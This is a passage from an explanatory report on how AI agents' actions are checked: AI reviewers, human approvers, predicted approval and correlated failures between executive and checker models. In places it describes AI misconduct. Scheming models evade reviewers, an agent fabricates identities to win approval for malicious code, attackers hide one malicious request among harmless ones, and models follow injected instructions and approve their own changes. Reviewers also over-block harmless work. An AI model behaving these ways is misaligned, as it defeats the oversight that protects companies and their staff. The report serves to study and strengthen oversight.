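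Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intentions, but on the recorded Codex actions, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 when a stronger OpenAI model reviewed them. With a stronger Claude model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer every request that reached the second stage, and the software counts a missing answer as a block. In another test, the stronger Claude model blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23.

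Even when the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it recognised lacked authorisation. In one run, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually citing that the action was small in scale or could be undone. A company that wants missing authorisation to be enough for a block has to say so in the deputy's instructions.

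The clearer requests helped the executives more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. A company should therefore give its payment rules to the executive as well as the deputy, although this offers little protection if the executive ignores them.

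Accurate verdicts on single actions don't always make whole tasks much safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested reviewers for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best reviewer correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Yet when it supervised an agent through 45 tasks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. The reviewer had been noticeably less accurate on actions from this kind of task, where the danger lay in details of the computer's current state.

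### What a 90% catch rate lets through

The number of harmful actions that get past a reviewer also depends on how many the executive proposes. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer. Suppose that 5 of those were harmful, and that the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer | 5 | 715 | 720 |
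| Blocked | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Approved | 0.5 | 711.4 | 711.9 |

The reviewer blocks about 4 harmless actions, nearly as many as the harmful ones it blocks, because far more of the actions are harmless. If only 1 of the 720 actions were harmful, about four in five blocks would be mistakes.

If the reviewer approves half a harmful action per 10,000, or 50 per million, an executive that takes 10,000 actions a day would get a harmful one approved every two days on average. If each of those were a 400,000 euro payment to a thief, the expected loss would be 20 euros per action, including each email the executive reads. With AmPermBench's miss rate of about 70%, the rate of approved harmful actions would be 350 per million. Neither rate includes harm done inside the sandbox.

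The reviewer in this example approves 98.9% of requests. A reviewer with the same false-block rate that caught no harmful requests would approve 99.5%. OpenAI's approval rate of 99.1% is therefore good evidence that Auto-review rarely gets in the way, but almost no evidence about how much harm it stops.

### The limits the companies name

Neither company claims that its reviewer stops every risky action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers got Auto-review to approve commands it should have stopped, and they don't expect reviewers of this type to offer certainty. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned at launch that risky actions might get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the reviewer lacks context about the systems involved. AmPermBench later combined these two conditions.

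OpenAI also says that Auto-review does not protect against *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could stay inside the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless. OpenAI relies on other methods for this risk, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, because those were the failures it had examples of. Anthropic points out that the reviewer can still stop a model with hidden aims if the resulting action breaks a rule. But the reviewer would have no grounds to block an AI executive that quietly favoured one supplier through invoices that each looked ordinary.

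In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

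## Human approvers, and predictions of what they would approve

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools hand some decisions back to a person, as in the invoice example, where the treasurer decides when the deputy can't. This is a safeguard only if people read what they approve.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To compare people with its AI reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

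The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

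If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the AI reviewer, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the AI reviewer. The testers caught 15% of the commands it caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of those who reached 50.

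Each tester faced a single dangerous prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few people are reliably good at catching them. It also measured only misses, not false blocks. The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and Anthropic used commands that were plainly dangerous. Other harmful actions can be harder to spot, such as a payment order to a thief, which looks like any other payment order.

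People have done better when checking was their whole task. The 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had only to approve or deny requests, and they denied 45% of the unsafe ones even with an ordinary prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that 34 people without a software background judged 18 everyday actions by a simulated assistant and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were trying to get coding work done, and each prompt interrupted them.

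### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides evidence from cases that ended badly. It analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

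If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability r depends on the number of reviews ℓ already done:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult coding actions. When the software escalated all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions.

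An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless requests were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time when the software escalated most routine actions. The attack failed when the software escalated about a quarter of them.

The paper acknowledges that these results follow from the fatigue Turan assumed. Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters even more, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session. If treasurers resemble those testers, fewer escalations would help but wouldn't make them good checkers.

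AI companies already accept part of this argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

An agent can also try to deceive the approver. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a UK government test in which an agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code, but failed. Tony Garcia, who runs security at the financial technology company Infineo, tells TechTarget that overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than manipulation.

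### Asking about plans instead

Claude Code users reject only 3% of single permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a harmless plan because they want something different, and a plan gives them more to disagree with. The 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans and are willing to refuse them, but it isn't evidence that they would catch a theft hidden in one.

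This suggests that the finance executive should ask the treasurer about the method before asking about the payments. For example, the executive might propose accepting any change of bank details if the bank reports a matching name. A treasurer who would approve the fourteenth payment of the morning with little scrutiny might well object to that rule, because it is short and plainly about fraud.

An approved plan protects the company only if the gate holds the executive to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews a study which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

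Mitchell and colleagues also warn that supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to do it. They take the idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as a machine does more, and becomes less able to step in when it fails. A treasurer who no longer handles ordinary invoices, for example, will gradually forget what they look like.

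### Officials, recruiters and nurses

Professional training doesn't reliably solve these problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes.

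Much of that evidence concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

People also overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. People reject good algorithmic advice and accept bad advice because they find it hard to tell the two apart.

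There are exceptions. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A more recent exception comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored the gender fairness of recruiters' choices, with higher scores being fairer. An AI system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates that recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813, and those who searched after viewing the recommendations scored highest. Recruiters compare many candidates and do much of the search themselves, which may keep them more alert than waiting for a rare error would.

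Hospitals have the closest match to a payment gate, because many of them require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses:

| What happened when a double check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
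|---|---|---|
| The second nurse checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| The first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always did the mandatory checks, but these were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This may be because nurses asked for a second opinion when they had a specific doubt, or because the more careful nurses asked more often. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

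Proper checks are even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double check could have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the error.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible, since hardly any of the checks in the children's hospital were independent. For the treasurer, an independent check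 means phoning the supplier. A reassuring summary from the executive makes the check more like those in the table's second row.

### Who takes the blame

A human approver who can't stop bad actions may still be useful to the company as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this role to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

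Green gives the example of a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested based on a facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it. The chief called the investigation sloppy, although the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green argues that human oversight lets institutions praise the algorithm when it works and blame its operator when it doesn't.

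Suppose the deputy escalates 300 payments a day and the treasurer approves one that goes to a thief. The record will show that a qualified person authorised it, but may not show that the treasurer had 90 seconds for each payment or that nobody supplied the old phone number. The treasurer can fairly share the blame if the job allowed for a proper check, but otherwise most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the job.

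Green therefore thinks public agencies should show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and should get public approval for the algorithm itself. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

### An approver who has to understand

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a more demanding kind of approval in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the AI system would have to ask a person for approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK". The AI might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them.

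For the invoice, the quiz might include questions about how the company learned about the new account and who has confirmed it. A treasurer who has to answer "from an email" and "nobody" will probably call to verify the account.

Schulman calls the idea deeply flawed. It would slow everything down, so there would be pressure to drop it. Schulman worries most that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. Schulman's example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation won similar protection, many of the benefits of AI would disappear.

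The delay depends on how many decisions reach a person. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 requests went to the AI reviewer and three reached users. If each lesson and quiz took ten minutes, those three would take half an hour, while all 720 would take 120 hours. The quiz is therefore practical only if a checker decides nearly all the requests without involving a person.

Another difficulty is that the AI would be explaining its own proposal. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, including wrong ones. An executive that treats the thief's email as true could teach the treasurer the same mistake and then set a quiz that the treasurer passes. A better quiz would draw its questions from the vendor register and the bank's reply. In some experiments, people made better decisions when they were asked for their own answer before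 seeing the algorithm's.

Schulman wants the model itself to enforce the requirement, which he calls a leash. An approval gate would be safer, because it works even if the model stops cooperating.

### Predicting the treasurer's answer

If careful human judgement is too slow to apply to every action, an AI system could try to predict it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using such predictions to choose actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

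chosen action = argmax over a of E[Hugh's rating of a]

A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever best achieves its goal, even if that meant getting around the bank's "close match" result. An approval-directed executive would phone the supplier if it correctly predicted that the treasurer would rate the call above the payment.

That is a design for the executive, but the same kind of prediction could run a checker. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* sets out Christiano's version, which for the invoice would work like this:

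1. The executive proposes the payment.
2. A model predicts what the treasurer would say if consulted.
3. The software makes a random draw. With a small probability, say 0.001%, it sends the case to the treasurer, who can take hours or days over it.
4. Whatever the draw, the gate follows the model's prediction.
5. If the treasurer did get the case, the answer shows whether the prediction was right and helps to train the model.

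At a sampling rate of 0.001%, an executive that proposes 10,000 actions a day would consult the treasurer once every ten days on average. One person could supervise many such systems and still consider each sampled case carefully. The sampling has to be unpredictable, because an executive that could predict which cases a person would see could behave well in those cases alone.

For irreversible payments, a company should change the fourth step so that the order waits for the real treasurer if the model predicts an objection or has low confidence in its prediction. The random sample is still necessary because, without it, the treasurer would see only the held payments, and nobody would discover the thefts that the model wrongly predicts the treasurer would approve.

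Checking only a small sample of requests finds such thefts slowly. In the earlier illustration, every 10,000 actions included 720 requests, 5 of which were harmful. If the treasurer judged 1% of the requests, about seven a day, a harmful one would appear in the sample only once every 20 days on average.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a model can predict people's decisions about sharing data with an agent. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, so even its confident predictions were wrong about once in 18 times. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions, and one to four examples of those decisions raised it by 10.8%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much harm a model catches. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts,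 so a model that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time without catching any harm.

The result also depends on which human answer the model learns to predict. A model trained on the clicks of Anthropic's testers would learn to approve dangerous commands most of the time. Christiano's design avoids this by predicting what the person would say after long consideration. He also suggests a way to test whether the prediction is good enough. For a few hundred past payments, the treasurer would first give a quick verdict and later spend an hour on each. If the model predicted the considered verdicts better than the treasurer's own quick ones did, there would be much less reason to ask the treasurer each time.

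### Whether predicted consent is consent

Even a perfect prediction would leave the treasurer without a say in the particular payment. Someone asked for consent can normally refuse, even for a new reason or for no reason. The treasurer can give real consent to the whole arrangement, as a customer does to a standing order, but that consent covers only the kinds of payment the treasurer had in mind. It might cover a routine payment to a new account, but hardly a decision to move all the company's cash out of its bank.

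Whether a prediction can replace a person's approval depends on what the approval is for. If the company only wants to avoid bad payments, an accurate prediction is enough, and may work better than a tired person's review. If a supplier, a court or a regulator needs to know that a person made the decision, a prediction isn't enough. The EU's rule that a payment code be specific to the amount and the payee likewise assumes that someone authorised that payment.

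Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake the human would also have made. A weak predictor may make errors that a person would have caught, but it still aims to follow the person's preferences rather than some other goal.

Novel cases are harder, partly because a considered answer can depend on facts nobody has yet. The treasurer's decision on the 400,000 euros depends on what the supplier says on the phone. A model that doesn't know the outcome of the call can predict only that the treasurer would make it. That prediction is useful, because the deputy can then arrange the call, but it leaves open whether the treasurer would approve. In the case of the failing bank, the treasurer might not know what to think even after a day's reflection, and a model could infer little from the treasurer's past decisions about invoices.

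Sending uncertain predictions to a person helps only when the model detects that a case is new. A fraud designed to look ordinary would produce a confident prediction, so it would not be sent to a person.

An agent rewarded for approval may also learn to look good instead of being good. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises this objection to Christiano's work. Part of its answer is that an agent with a roughly correct understanding of human preferences will see that people want it to ask questions and avoid manipulating them. Their answers can then correct its remaining errors. That is plausible if the agent's initial understanding is close enough, but it gives no way to check whether a particular executive's was. Christiano concedes that a system determined to cut the human out of the loop would find many opportunities.

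### Oversight set in advance

People can also decide the rules before the agent starts, which saves the treasurer's attention. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't oversee an agent by reacting to single actions when it takes dozens an hour, because reviewing them all defeats the purpose of delegating. In their example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense alone, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision.

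They propose that the person in charge write a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content. For the finance executive, it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay valid invoices on time |
| Limits of authority | Never change the vendor register without approval |
| Considerations | Small suppliers suffer most from late payment; a lost payment may be unrecoverable |
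| Escalation triggers | New bank details, an unfamiliar kind of request, or a drift in who gets paid late |

The agent works within the agenda, and the person later compares the record with it and adds whatever was missing. The agenda includes considerations because no list of rules covers every case. A finance director might discover from three months of records that the executive always delays paying the smallest suppliers, and only then write down that this is unacceptable.

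Baum and colleagues also redefine responsibility so that whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm within its scope, even if they did nothing wrong. They must give reasons for what happened, and they are blamed only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. This is fairer than a moral crumple zone, because whoever wrote the agenda is questioned before the clerk who clicked. However, the account covers only a single person in charge and explicitly excludes institutions in that role, so a company would have to decide for itself who answers.

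They acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could become "oversight theatre", which produces documents without changing what the agent does. Yan's experiment gives some reason to worry about how people would use such an agenda. Besides the 34 participants who approved every action, 44 had an AI reviewer that escalated some actions, and 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

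| | Approve every action | AI reviewer escalates | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that participants or rules blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who set rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually approved when asked. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task ran, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of them. In the group with an AI reviewer, the reviewer escalated all seven such actions to every participant, and participants still approved nearly half of them.

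Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 rule-setters asked about it approved it. Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The difference from the AI reviewer's group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

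## Whether checker and executive fail together

For any checker, a 90% catch rate is an average over many kinds of mistake, and no executive makes every kind equally often. If the AI finance executive mostly makes the kinds its checker is bad at catching, the checker will catch far fewer than 90% of the executive's mistakes.

### Two error rates and their covariance

Suppose that 2% of the situations the executive meets are hard, such as a fraudulent email in the supplier's usual style. In those situations the executive errs 40% of the time, and the checker misses 60% of the errors. In all other situations the executive errs 0.2% of the time and the checker misses 9%. Over 10,000 situations, that gives:

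| | Situations | Executive's mistakes | Mistakes the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 48 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| All | 10,000 | 99.6 | 49.8 |

Averaged over all situations, the executive errs about 1% of the time and the checker has a miss rate of about 10%. About 50 in 10,000 situations end in a mistake that gets through, whereas multiplying the two rates gives only 10. The checker catches only half of this executive's mistakes, though it would catch 90% if they were spread evenly over all situations.

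Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. Let b(x) be the probability that the executive errs in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the error. Then:

P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for the average over the situations the company meets. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the two rates tend to be high in the same situations. In the example, the covariance contributes 0.4 percentage points, four times as much as the product of the averages.

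The formula assumes that the two systems err independently within any one situation, so their errors overlap only because some situations are harder than others. If the checker reads the executive's explanation and adopts its mistake, that assumption fails and more mistakes get through than the formula predicts.

The idea comes from research on redundant software, in which separate programmers write several programs for the same job. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. If failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ, which is smaller by the variance of θ. That variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers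 who have never met will write programs that fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. An executive and a checker do different jobs, so a company could in principle find a checker that is most reliable where the executive is least reliable. Such a pair would let through fewer mistakes than if the two failed independently.

### Measuring the overlap

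Ghanem measures the overlap with the *coincident-failure ratio*:

ratio = P(escape) / (E[b] × E[t])

The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the executive's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. In the example, that is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. A ratio of 1 means the checker and executive fail independently.

To estimate the ratio, the company could collect bad payments that the executive proposed, add bad payments written by fraud specialists, and mix both with harmless ones. If the deputy approves 10 of the executive's 20 bad payments and 20 of the specialists' 200, the ratio is 5. But with only 20 mistakes from the executive, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 7. Ghanem recommends a separate estimate for each kind of fault and a new one whenever either model changes. The test cases should also stay secret, since an adversary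 who learns them can prepare for them.

Finding the executive's mistakes is the difficult part. If the company knows only about the bad payments that the deputy blocked, its sample leaves out every mistake that both systems made, and the ratio is far too low. The company has to look for those missed mistakes in suppliers' complaints, fraud reports from the bank and audits of approved payments.

Most published catch rates come from constructed attacks, so they are little help in estimating the fraction's numerator. Anthropic's figures for auto mode come closer. Dividing its miss rate on real actions that went too far (17%) by its miss rate on synthetic data leaks (5.7%) gives about 3, but the two sets contain different kinds of harm.

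A low ratio can also be misleading. No miss rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can reach 10 for a checker that misses 10% of mistakes from elsewhere, but only 2 for one that misses half. The same calculation works for two checkers. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both the testers and the AI reviewer, 1.10 times as many as expected if their misses were independent. The testers missed so many dangerous commands that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16, so a ratio of 1.10 doesn't show that the misses were close to independent.

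### Programs written apart that failed together

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

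In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests, including two in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, multiple programs would have failed together in only about 126 tests.

Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave strikingly similar accounts of what they had found difficult. The researchers didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. The programs were short and the experiment covered a single problem, so its tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

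Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent products, in three programming languages. More than one program failed on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different products in which both had failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

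Both experiments compare systems doing the same job, whereas a checker's job is easier in one respect, because it only has to recognise a mistake, not avoid making one. Still, a model that would have drawn the wrong circle would probably not flag it when another model draws it.

### What a different model family fixes

Language models also make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others to anyone, but it still makes a second opinion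 less useful.

More accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer, even when they came from different developers. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Upgrading both the executive and the checker may therefore reduce their total mistakes but increase the share that both make.

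Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, using the grader's own answers as the answer key. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Some graders especially overrated models from their own developer. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong. A weak deputy checking a strong executive would similarly block actions it should approve.

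The obvious way to keep the checker and executive from failing together is to take them from different model families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps, using 15 models from five families. They counted how often two models judging the same claims both accepted a false one. To read each model's judgement, they used a simple classifier trained on its internal activity.

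Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The arithmetic explains why. For two models that each accept a share p of false claims, with a correlation r between their errors:

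P(both accept) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. A company that gives up accuracy to get a checker from another model family could therefore easily end up accepting more false claims.

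Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company learns far more by testing its particular executive and deputy than by looking at who made them. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independence by technical, managerial and financial separation. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have this separation while licensing the same model.

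Using a checker from a different model family may help more when the checker judges another model's output. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they expect that errors may overlap more when a model judges another's output. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had three or five AI-written programs vote on each result. Voting achieved about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

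Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could use this test on past payments by asking its executive and deputy, in separate conversations, whether the account belongs to the supplier and whether it belongs to someone else. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, such as when both identify the thief's account as the supplier's and deny that it belongs to someone else.

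### What a fresh context fixes

The simplest checker is the executive itself, asked in the same conversation whether the payment it just proposed is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation.

In one test, models wrote software fixes and then rated whether the fixes were correct. In a new conversation, they scored a working fix higher than a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Scores rose more for bad fixes than for good ones. In another test, after models followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, they were five times as likely to approve the resulting change when it appeared as their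 own work.

Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically moving its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

Planted tests can miss this bias entirely. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's fixes into the conversation as if the rater had written them, the 99% figure didn't drop. A company that tests its executive's self-review on old frauds would see the same good result, but the self-review would do worse on the executive's own proposals.

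Moving the proposal and its history into a new conversation removes the leniency that comes from having just made the proposal. OpenAI's Auto-review already judges actions in a separate model call. But a new conversation doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the model doesn't know that a new account needs a phone call, it won't know it in the new conversation either. Moving the proposal also doesn't address deliberate collusion, which a model could attempt from any conversation.

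### What a written rule or a fixed program fixes

Catching a mistake that comes from missing knowledge requires something outside both models. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of five short programs and had four AI reviewers from three model families check each program five times. One program broke a medical coding rule that codes for the external cause of an injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it every time. Another program had swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the error every time, but Anthropic's Claude wrongly identified the swapped figures as the official ones in all five runs.

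Zietsman also wrote the correct behaviour of each program as a set of automatic tests, and these caught all five bugs. That comparison favours the tests, since whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The reviewers' misses are more informative, because using a different model family helped with the fuel rule but not the medical one. A company's private rule about confirming new bank accounts is in no public training data. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' permission tests, reviewers from three companies missed far less once the request stated the limits.

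A written rule gives the executive and the checker a new way to fail together, because both may misread it. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous passage about angles. If a company's rule says only that someone must "verify" a new account, both systems may accept a bank's name match as enough.

A fixed program can't misread the rule the way a model does, because it only compares the account number on the payment order with the one in the vendor register. For the faults it covers, it is about as independent of the executive as a checker can be, provided that the executive can't edit the register. Its weakness, according to Ghanem, is that it catches only the faults its programmers foresaw. It also can't check whether the rule itself is wrong, which only the people responsible for the rule can decide.

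### Whether a person fails differently

People also share blind spots. Human programmers made the overlapping errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and criminals developed fraudulent emails to fool people before any AI executive paid invoices.

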